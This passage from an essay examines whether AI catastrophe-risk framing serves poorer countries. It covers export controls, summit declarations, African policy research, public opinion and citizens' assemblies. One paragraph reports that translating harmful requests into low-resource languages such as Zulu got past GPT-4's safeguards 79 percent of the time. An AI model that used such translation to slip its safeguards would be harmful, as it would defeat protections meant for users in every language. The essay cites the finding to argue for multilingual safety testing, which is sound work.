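Someone who believes treatment would let people live 1,400 years should accept a large risk for even a small chance of getting it, but someone who expects ordinary medical progress, and expects to be among the last to benefit, should accept hardly any risk.

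Because the simple model uses averages, it also leaves out fairness. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. A plan that killed the poorest 97 percent so that the rest could live for centuries would get the same score as a gamble that everyone faced equally. Bostrom doesn't endorse such a plan.

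In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, commenters also objected that the model doesn't fully capture existing people's wishes for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. One commenter feared that the powerful would use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Another asked why the paper gives so little space to ordinary biotechnology, which might extend lives without the same danger. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He also said that he doesn't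 hold the view that only existing people count, but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics.

If launching advanced AI requires the consent of a majority of the world's people, a pause may require it too, and a majority has approved neither. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, which is a reason to require consent for the launch first. A patient is no worse off than before if a pause delays the invention of a drug she needs. But a government that forbids a willing company to sell her hospital a chip is doing more than failing to help, because it stops the company from helping her.

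### Chips and closed models

Export controls treat countries differently from the start, whereas a worldwide limit on training would apply the same rule to everyone, though with unequal effects. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that capped sales of advanced chips to most countries but exempted 18 allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The default cap was roughly 50,000 chips per country over three years, half as many as Elon Musk's xAI had put in a single data centre in 2024. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

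Few poor countries could have afforded 50,000 chips anyway. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves many governments little money for AI industries of their own. Access to models that others have built matters more to them. A company that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on its own servers can raise the price or cut off a country. If it publishes the weights, a university in Kano can adapt the model to Hausa and keep running it for the price of the hardware. But nobody can recall published weights, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be available everywhere.

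According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei used his pacing essay to call on Washington to limit chip exports to China, withhold the equipment to make chips, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. These measures would also affect other countries. For example, a Malaysian data centre that rents computing time to Chinese companies would lose those customers.

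The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from *Targeting China's AI*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It objects to the order of the plan, in which the United States would first widen its lead by restricting China and then negotiate a slowdown from that position. It also objects to Amodei's call for action against "distillation", or training a model on another model's outputs. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* quotes another state newspaper, China Daily, which compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes China's minister of state security, who wrote that some countries use the language of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology.

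These statements come from a government that wants the chips, and from its newspapers. But Beijing did not deny the danger. The Straits Times reports that on 14 September a Chinese standards body updated the country's safety framework to warn that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. Amodei had cited the same danger two days earlier. The two sides were arguing about who should slow down first and who should be ahead afterwards.

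Supporters of controls answer that it matters who is ahead. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules, and should protect their advantage in computing power. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Controls could keep a rival from catching up during a slowdown. They may also be one of the few ways to enforce a pause, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

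That last argument gives a neutral reason, since people can want an enforceable pause whatever they think of the American or Chinese government. The case for an American lead is different. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called controls "existentially important" while arguing that they keep democratic countries ahead. A Brazilian may want to survive, and may even prefer democracy, without wanting a few American companies to control a technology her country depends on. Under Patten's test, unequal treatment needs an especially strong justification. Controls on any country that refused to let inspectors into its data centres, including the United States, would be much easier to defend as a safety measure than controls on a named rival.

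### Who would suffer from a disaster?

The distributive charge, as described so far, covers only what poorer countries lose by waiting. They might also lose more than richer countries if AI went wrong, like the country whose hospitals had no generators in the earlier example. In a pandemic, for instance, a country that imports its vaccines may have to wait for them. In January 2022, a year after vaccination against Covid-19 began in rich countries, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

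Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but a smaller disaster might kill a larger share of the poor. Suppose an engineered pathogen would kill 20 percent of people in the poorer country of the earlier example and 5 percent in the richer one. The two-year delay would then have to lower the probability of the disaster by 0.8 percentage points to break even for the poorer country, and by 0.4 points to break even for the richer one. The poorer country would need twice the reduction that the richer one needs, compared with eight times for extinction. If, in addition, only a quarter of the health benefits reached the poorer country, its break-even would fall to 0.2 points, and it would have more reason than the richer country to want the delay.

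Whether the poor benefit more from speed or caution therefore depends on the country they live in. A country with many sick people and a decent health service should worry more about delay than disaster, while the reverse is true where new medicines rarely arrive and the power grid and hospitals are fragile.

Neither kind of country has much say over how AI is released or restricted. The companies that decide when to release a frontier model are mostly American or Chinese, as are the governments best placed to stop them. An official in Dhaka can't veto a dangerous launch or overturn an export ban. Gill and Dhar note in *AI will not scale global​ly without new capacity infrastructure* that the United Nations' new dialogue on AI governance gives every country a formal seat, but that seat doesn't come with a vote on whether a model is released.

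### Paying for caution

Rich countries could slow AI and compensate the people who lose out. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that some malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, saving 80,000 other people in the poorer country would cost $400 million, or $8 per inhabitant. The price would rise once the cheapest opportunities were funded, and saving someone else's child does not compensate a mother whose own child dies waiting for the delayed technology. Still, the cost would be small for the richer country if it really gains from the pause.

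It would be difficult to get anyone to pay compensation for a pause in AI. Latif reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. But aid from rich countries fell by 6 percent in 2024 and probably by another 9 to 17 percent in 2025. Even a 9 percent cut is about $19 billion, more than six times the fund. Latif worries that donors will use impressive AI projects as cover for reducing aid, and they could use a promise of compensation in the same way.

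Shared access would be a more direct remedy. Gill and Dhar compare an engineer in London, who can test a new version of a crop forecast every 30 minutes, with one in Lagos, who may wait days for access to a computer. They propose a system like the network of 170 computing centres in 42 countries that particle physicists built to analyse data from CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Countries would agree on common standards for using each other's computers, pool data on health, farming and languages, and train regulators. Such a system could coexist with a pause, because forecasting crops doesn't require a model near the frontier. Its operators would have to check that nobody combined the centres to train a model that the pause forbids.

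Technology transfer is harder to combine with safety, because the chips that run a model for designing vaccines can also run one for designing pathogens. A government could share the results instead, for example by licensing AI-designed medicines to manufacturers in poorer countries on the day they are approved. Licensing HIV drugs this way would have helped African patients more than sharing the laboratory equipment used to discover them. But many governments also want the technology itself, including the BRICS countries, which said so in a joint declaration on AI.

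Two older treaties offer models for compensating countries that accept restrictions. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund created soon afterwards has given them more than $4 billion to replace the chemicals. This arrangement largely worked. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to make them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many of these countries think the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain.

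Giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply would make little sense for dangerous AI, because a model trained in an exempt country could kill people anywhere. The provisions for money and access are easier to copy. Poorer countries could ask for a treaty under which the limits on training lapse if the payments stop, but they would be threatening to end a protection that they need as much as anyone. They would be safer if rich countries paid several years of contributions into the fund before the pause began.

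## Is avoiding AI catastrophe a shared priority outside the West?

A treaty that paid poorer countries to accept limits on AI would work only if their governments wanted the limits as well as the money. Defenders of survival-first framing think these governments would want the limits, because people everywhere want to avoid catastrophe. Preventing the release of a pathogen designed with AI is not just a Western aim if a farmer in Kenya and a lawyer in London both fear it.

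Their shared fear would support only the value claim, because the farmer may still want her government to repair the clinic before it spends anything on AI. To support the rank claim, defenders need evidence of what governments and citizens would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

### Bletchley, New Delhi and BRICS

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries there included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and considered it urgent to understand these dangers better.

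They did not mention extinction or put catastrophe first. They called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" too, and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity.

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's emphasis on development. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration but never in the New Delhi text (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*). The New Delhi text's closest reference to risk is a line on the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". It is mostly about affordable access to AI, skills,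 science and energy, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its 11 members unanimously adopted their own New Delhi Declaration in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the declaration's main passage on AI, which lists "mitigating potential risks" after access, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. Most of the digital dangers the leaders named were familiar, such as malicious software, cybercrime, hate speech and deepfakes.

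| | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | BRICS, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, on the embassy's list | 11 member countries |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned | "Potential risks" in the main passage on AI |
| Development | Support for poorer countries' capacity in AI | The main subject | Wider access to AI and a fairer future for the Global South |

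Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports 91 endorsements of the February text, compared with the embassy's 89, presumably because some governments signed late.

### What a signature is worth

The declarations moved away from catastrophe, but this doesn't necessarily mean that governments stopped fearing it, because a summit's host has a large influence on its agenda. Britain wanted to discuss frontier AI, while India wanted to discuss development. Many of the same governments adopted the declarations. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi, and Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates adopted all three declarations. The United States and Britain also endorsed the New Delhi text, so its omission of risk can't be peculiar to the Global South.

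Signing also seems to have required little of governments. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Like the one-sentence statement on extinction, the declaration gained signatures by leaving out most of what people would have disputed. Kenya's signature at Bletchley is good evidence that its government considered an AI catastrophe possible, but no evidence that it would delay a power station to prevent one.

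A missing signature is equally poor evidence of indifference. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, and only three of Africa's 54 countries signed.

Spending would be a better test of priority, but only if we adjust for national income. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, or about 0.004 percent of its annual output. The same share of Kenya's output would be about $4 million, enough for a small office. Comparing the two budgets in dollars would make Kenya look far less concerned even if the two governments cared equally.

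In September 2026, BRICS leaders committed to implementing their longer July 2025 statement on AI, which gives a better idea of what they fear. In it, they asked for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", for countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks", and for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence. But their stated worry about artificial general intelligence was that a few actors might control it, which would deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. At the same summit, President Lula of Brazil said that AI must not be a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

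Some of what the BRICS leaders want would make a survival-first policy harder to carry out. They claim a right for every country to develop AI and ask for easier access to "critical components", which would include advanced chips. They also encourage open-source development, which would make any dangerous model impossible to recall once released. Their guidelines exclude military AI, which poses some of the most serious dangers. They say the world must avoid only one thing "at all costs", which is fragmented and duplicated governance. They want the United Nations to be at the centre instead, and in their 2026 declaration (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026) they ask for more officials from developing countries in senior UN posts.

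These governments might still accept a limit on dangerous models if it applied equally to American companies and the UN had helped negotiate it. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has supported outside checks on AI companies, as have many people who fear extinction, but he could want them to prevent fraud, foreign dependence or a pandemic. Governments can agree on a measure without agreeing on which danger matters most, and that agreement may be more useful to the measure's defenders than another declaration.

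### An African agenda for AI safety

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, African researchers also define AI safety to include existential risks, along with security, socio-economic and environmental ones (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). They regard the risks of frontier models as universal, "although their distribution and impact will not be equal".

Most of their examples are harms that have already begun. In Kenya's 2022 elections, people used altered audio clips and automated accounts to inflame ethnic tensions. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that police will use face-recognition cameras against the opposition. The telecommunications company MTN has introduced a chatbot that does some of its call-centre staff's work.

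Segun and colleagues also write about "loss of control". Most writers on existential risk use this phrase to mean that nobody can stop an AI, but Segun and colleagues use it to mean that the wrong people control one. They fear that groups such as Boko Haram, which raids Nigerian army bases, will capture weapons that use AI, or that private military contractors will use AI without oversight.

Their account of disinformation comes closer to describing a global catastrophe. During the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false rumours led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. If someone released an engineered virus, rumours written and circulated by AI could help it cross borders. A Congolese doctor would have good reason to fear this even without knowing the work of Bostrom or other Western writers on existential risk.

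Segun and colleagues use an index of responsible AI to find out what African countries are doing about AI safety. The index records evidence of government frameworks, government actions, and work by companies, universities and campaigners. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 had evidence of at least one of these, and only Kenya had evidence of all three.

These figures measure more than concern about catastrophe. The index category is "safety, accuracy and reliability", so a rule about the accuracy of medical software might count. The figures also reflect a lack of resources. Less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, so researchers there would struggle to run the complex tests that safety institutes in rich countries use on frontier models.

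The paper's action plan has five parts: protecting the people most exposed to harm, founding an African AI safety institute, educating the public, building an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and holding a yearly African Union forum. The paper includes catastrophe in its agenda but does not put it first. It raises the concern that the most influential governments will focus on technical safety and overlook lost jobs and other social effects, which could hurt Africa more.

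### What African governments emphasise

Ministers, unlike researchers, have to keep public support, and they talk mostly about growth. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements about AI issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union. They also studied the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They read each document in full and coded it by hand, because they judged the set too small and too varied to sort by topic with software.

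Iluobe and Selvan rated all 14 strategies high for emphasis on development. They gave the same rating to every government's speeches and statements except Morocco's, which they rated medium. Their ratings for emphasis on safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
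| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia's strategy has a medium-high rating, but its leaders' speeches have a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The speeches are probably the better guide to priorities, because a strategy can include a careful chapter on risk that no minister mentions.

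Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They find that governments write almost entirely about proximate risks. One explanation is that proximate risks have identifiable victims, fit existing laws, and sometimes embarrass politicians, as when someone makes a deepfake of a minister.

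The study is useful but small, and its categories overlap. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound much like concentrated power, yet Iluobe and Selvan cite it as an example of attention to proximate risks. They sometimes describe the attention to structural risks as little, and once as seemingly none. Because their structural category combines dependence on foreign companies with rogue AI, we can't tell from a low score how much a government fears either one. They also left out some documents because of language and covered only occasions when AI was a central subject.

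Iluobe and Selvan consider whether AI safety is a luxury that should wait until governments have provided schools and electricity. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu takes roughly this view. He said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" when people there lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and job losses have already arrived, and that dependence on foreign systems is growing and will be hard to reverse.

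Their answer is convincing for those harms. It is weaker for a rogue superintelligence, which may never exist and which Zambia could do little to prevent. A Zambian minister may fear it as much as a British minister does, but spend her time on hospitals because Zambia, unlike Britain, has no laboratory that can test it.

### Writers in Asia and Latin America

Several prominent Asian and Latin American figures have called for action against catastrophic risk. The Chinese researchers Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They were therefore saying how much priority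 this work should have over other research, as well as that it matters.

In September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. Its signatories, including former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to ban. The risks they listed included engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human-rights violations. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, has written about AI regulation and how Argentina could feed itself if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

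Others think the usual account of AI risk starts in the wrong place. Singh and Vale, for example, would start with harm to vulnerable people in the Global South. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts on AI from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and Zambia. The risks they raised repeatedly were companies taking data without consent, communities losing power over the systems they use, exploited labour, and cultures that AI represents badly or not at all. One interviewee in New Zealand mentioned killer robots, but only to say that sensational stories had frightened teenagers.

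These interviews don't establish that the experts are unconcerned about catastrophe. The interviewers first asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy, and only later invited them to talk about risks in general. After half an hour discussing fairness, most people would probably think of unfairness when asked about risks. The answers might have been different if the list had begun with pandemics, cyberattacks and the ability to stop a machine. The sample is also small and self-selected, since only 17 of the 62 suitable people the researchers identified agreed to take part.

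### Asking the public

Large cross-national surveys usually cover AI in daily life rather than extinction. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both. The median shares across countries were 34 percent more concerned, 16 percent more excited and 42 percent equally both. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to about half in the United States and Italy. It was also almost half in Brazil, so the results do not divide neatly between the West and everyone else.

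People can be excited about AI in daily life and still fear that it will kill everyone, or worry about losing their jobs without expecting a catastrophe. The Pew figures are therefore weak evidence of how people in any country view extinction risk. They are better evidence of whom people would trust to prevent it. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Many people who want protection from dangerous AI may not want it from the United States or China, the two countries that build most AI.

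Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Pew's interviewers visited people at home in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Ipsos, a polling company, does much of its international polling online, and warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Suppose that 30 percent of a country's people are regularly online, and that 60 percent of them fear an AI catastrophe, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. An online poll would put the share of the country that fears one at 60 percent, when the true figure is 32 percent.

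Asking people whether they fear an AI catastrophe doesn't show how high a priority it is for them, however good the sample. Of 1,000 people in Lagos, 600 might tell a pollster they worry that AI might kill everyone, but perhaps none would mention AI if asked to name the three problems the government should deal with first. Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews people face to face across Africa, asks people which problems their government should address first, and unemployment has been a leading answer. Most interviews in its 2021 to 2023 round took place before AI was much in the news, so a newer round would be a fairer test.

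But there is little reason to expect Westerners to rank extinction much higher. In the American experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the least persuasive of six reasons to demand action on AI. If ordinary people in Ohio and Lagos both want to survive but put jobs first, then most people may accept the value claim but reject the rank claim. Those who rank extinction first would be a minority in the West as well.

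### Religious authorities

Some religious leaders reach more people than any of these researchers. Most of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics live in Latin America, Africa and Asia. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It reported researchers' fears that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, and asked readers to take the danger seriously.

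Pope Leo XIV, who was born in Chicago and spent many years as a missionary and bishop in Peru, wrote an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Iluobe and Selvan quote a passage in which he argues that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. He asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

That passage could support a pause, but its reason is that too few people are making the decisions. A company could meet the demand for safety and still fail Leo's test if it alone chose its model's values. Campaigners against extinction can therefore welcome his support for slowing down, but they cannot claim that he shares their ranking of priorities.

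Leaders of other faiths have agreed on principles for AI without saying much about catastrophe. In July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim, Shinto and other religious leaders met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed document whose principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They chose the city because of the atomic bomb, so they had mass death in mind, but the principles would apply to a bank's software as much as to a weapon. As with governments, a religious leader's signature is weak evidence of what believers would prioritize.

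### Is the concern borrowed?

Critics can make the opposite mistake and assume that an African or Asian who fears an AI catastrophe must have got the idea from the West. Frimpong's *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2024) comes close to this when it lists existential risk among Western worries, and technological dependence and inequality among African ones. His review drew on 150 works published between 2018 and 2023, and he could read only English. It would have missed anything in Chinese, Spanish or Swahili, as well as the African writing on frontier AI that followed the Bletchley summit.

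There is some evidence of Western influence. Iluobe and Selvan thank people who attended a 2026 effective altruism conference in London, and they note that Canadian and British public money paid for the work by Segun and colleagues. But foreign funders also support research on bias and labour rights in Africa, and few people dismiss that research as foreign. It matters more whether the reasons make sense for the people who give them. Iluobe and Selvan cite African countries' foreign dependence and their exclusion from the bodies that make the rules, rather than trillions of future lives.

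In Africa, optimism about AI may be at least as foreign as fear of it. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that large technology companies shape policy agendas by influencing which issues governments treat as priorities. A minister who describes AI as a shortcut to prosperity could have taken the phrase from a company's sales presentation, but that wouldn't mean Africans don't want prosperity. Similarly, even if fear of AI came from abroad, that wouldn't mean Africans don't want to avoid a catastrophe.

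African researchers can also find dangers that others overlook. Iluobe and Selvan cite work by Ireri and colleagues (2026), who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. For example, in 2023 researchers at Brown University gave GPT-4 dangerous requests in English, and it complied less than 1 percent of the time. When they translated each request into several languages with little training data, including Zulu, at least one translation got past the safeguards 79 percent of the time. Developers have improved their models since then, but a tester who knows only English can't check whether the safeguards now work as well in Zulu.

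## Can the survival standard be revised to meet the objections?

When researchers translate a safety test into Zulu, they protect more people without changing the test's purpose. Many critics of survival-first framing want larger changes, either to who decides which dangers matter or to what counts as a catastrophe. A defender can also give up on a shared standard and look for measures that people will support for different reasons.

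### Separating forecasts from values

In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp diagnosed problems with the techno-utopian approach and proposed remedies. Researchers would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They would also use methods from the wider field of risk assessment, recruit people with other backgrounds and views, and make their policy recommendations more democratic.

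Separating probability estimates from value judgments is the most direct answer to the charge of longtermism. An analyst could publish separate probabilities that an engineered pathogen will kill everyone, kill a tenth of humanity, or wipe out a small island nation, without saying how bad each outcome would be. Legislators could then apply their own values. A longtermist would look mainly at the chance of extinction, while a legislator from the island might care mainly about the danger to her nation.

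But the analyst has already made a value judgement by choosing which outcomes to estimate. If she leaves out the island, legislators will have no estimate for it. Recruiting more widely makes such omissions less likely, but less so if funders pick only applicants who share the field's assumptions.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to the technical agenda guiding research priorities. They argued that the dangers of advanced AI, current and future, call for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They also didn't want technologists alone to decide which risks count.

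For example, engineers might confirm that a hospital's software lets nurses overrule it. A sociotechnical team would also find out whether the nurses have time to do so and whether managers punish them for it. The same method applies to catastrophes, because a working off switch is little use if the person beside it would be fired for pressing it. The approach therefore brings present harms into safety research without dropping extinction risk. It takes more work, though, since a finding about one hospital may not hold in the next, and somebody still has to choose whom to consult.

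The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds on this work, finds significant overlap in what the rival camps want from AI, despite their past conflicts. That is encouraging, but people who want the same outcomes can still disagree about which to fund first.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed some of the most detailed plans for involving the public. In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the leading companies and national governments.

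Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose five companies each value a safe joint slowdown at 10, racing at 6, and slowing down while another company races at 0. A company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will do the same is above 60 percent. If each rival is 85 percent likely to keep a promise to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 52 percent, and the company should race. If inspections raise each rival's reliability to 95 percent, the chance rises to 81 percent, and the company should slow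 down.

Landemore and Tang think that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the risk limits they apply. Cooperation between rivals requires an observer that every side finds credible.

Their argument works only if nobody prefers the hare. If officials in Washington or Beijing value being ahead at 12, they will race however much they trust the other side. The assembly would then need to change what governments want, for example by making it embarrassing to refuse.

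In an earlier commentary for Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed filling such a body with randomly chosen citizens. The United Nations would commission the process, and a separate group, including former members of citizens' assemblies from the Global North and South, would help run it.

A random draw would correct much of the field's Western bias. Of 1,000 members drawn from the whole world, about 180 would be African and about 40 American. But the chance of drawing even one Tuvaluan would be about one in 800, so small peoples would need reserved seats, and somebody would have to decide which peoples get them.

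People can also refuse to serve. According to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, organisers of a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 24 percent of them were willing to attend for four days, which is about 176 people, or 2.5 percent of those invited. Organisers can balance such a group by age and sex, but it may still contain too many people who have strong opinions about AI or whose employers give them time off.

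Speed is another difficulty. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore suggested starting with an online consultation because a full worldwide process might take years. Chatbots would ask huge numbers of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would draft a statement from the answers within months. People would then correct the draft in live online discussions. Finally, national and local assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN.

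The chatbots belong to the companies whose power the public is supposed to check. Landemore acknowledges this conflict of interest, and cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. If such models summarised the world's opinions without checks, they could reproduce the cultural bias that the consultation was meant to correct.

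### What power would an assembly have?

Landemore doesn't expect the resulting principles to bind governments as a treaty would. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to chips on favourable terms. This gives the principles some force, but the loss would hurt a country without its own chips far more than the United States.

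She and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed something stronger for OpenAI. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggest adding a global citizens' assembly to the company's board or replacing the appointed members with one. Such an assembly could affect OpenAI's decisions, but the company's competitors could carry on as before.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would let citizens' assemblies decide how much risk a society should accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later judge whether officials respected those limits. Experts would diagnose accidents, because that takes specialised knowledge and often has to happen within hours. For example, an assembly might decide that no company may train models while investigating a suspected escape, and investigators would establish whether a model had escaped.

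This division of work shows a gap in the stag-hunt argument. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a larger model needs someone who can inspect data centres, which a randomly chosen group of citizens can't do. The assembly could, however, make the inspectors more trustworthy by approving their rules and reviewing their conduct.

DemocracyNext's *New Paper: Deliberative Muscles & AI* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide, but acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a deeper objection, arguing that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to enduring publics than to temporary groups of citizens. If a company breaks its promise, a trade union can strike again the next year, but an assembly has usually disbanded by then.

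An assembly would answer the charge that rich countries and companies choose the world's priorities, but it might not put survival first, just as the Americans in Trippenbach and colleagues' experiment did not. If the assembly ranked jobs above survival after hearing the evidence, a defender of the survival standard would have to accept the decision or admit that the assembly was never free to make it.

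### Counting the share of a people

Reformers could also change the standard to a proportional test, which would measure the share of each people that a disaster kills as well as the total number of deaths.

For example, a law might treat an event as a catastrophe if it killed a million people anywhere, or if it killed or permanently drove out a tenth of any one people. The second test would also need a minimum, such as 50 victims. Otherwise, a minibus crash that killed ten of the last hundred members of a community would qualify.

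The cases below show that the wording matters a great deal. The last column applies a different standard, which counts the destruction of a people as a catastrophe in itself.

| Disaster | A tenth of a people killed | A tenth killed or driven out | The group can no longer live as a people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Yes, the Tutsi | Yes | No, though the killers wanted this |
| The Rohingya, 2017 | No | Yes | Unclear |
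| Tuvalu, everyone evacuated | No | Yes | Depends on how they resettle |
| Five million deaths across India | No | No | No |

The Indian case would qualify only under the count of a million deaths, so the law needs both tests. Rwanda shows a weakness in the last column, because a people can survive a genocide that kills most of its members. A standard based on destruction should therefore cover a serious danger of destruction as well as destruction itself.

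A proportional test answers the complaint that thresholds ignore small peoples. It does not help people whom AI injures one at a time, or reduce the companies' influence. It also gives governments a reason to deny that a minority is a people. A 1989 international convention on Indigenous and tribal peoples treats self-identification as a fundamental criterion for identifying them. Following it would stop a hostile government from excluding its victims just by denying that they are a people, but officials would still need a way to handle doubtful claims.

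### Why the loss of a people might count in itself

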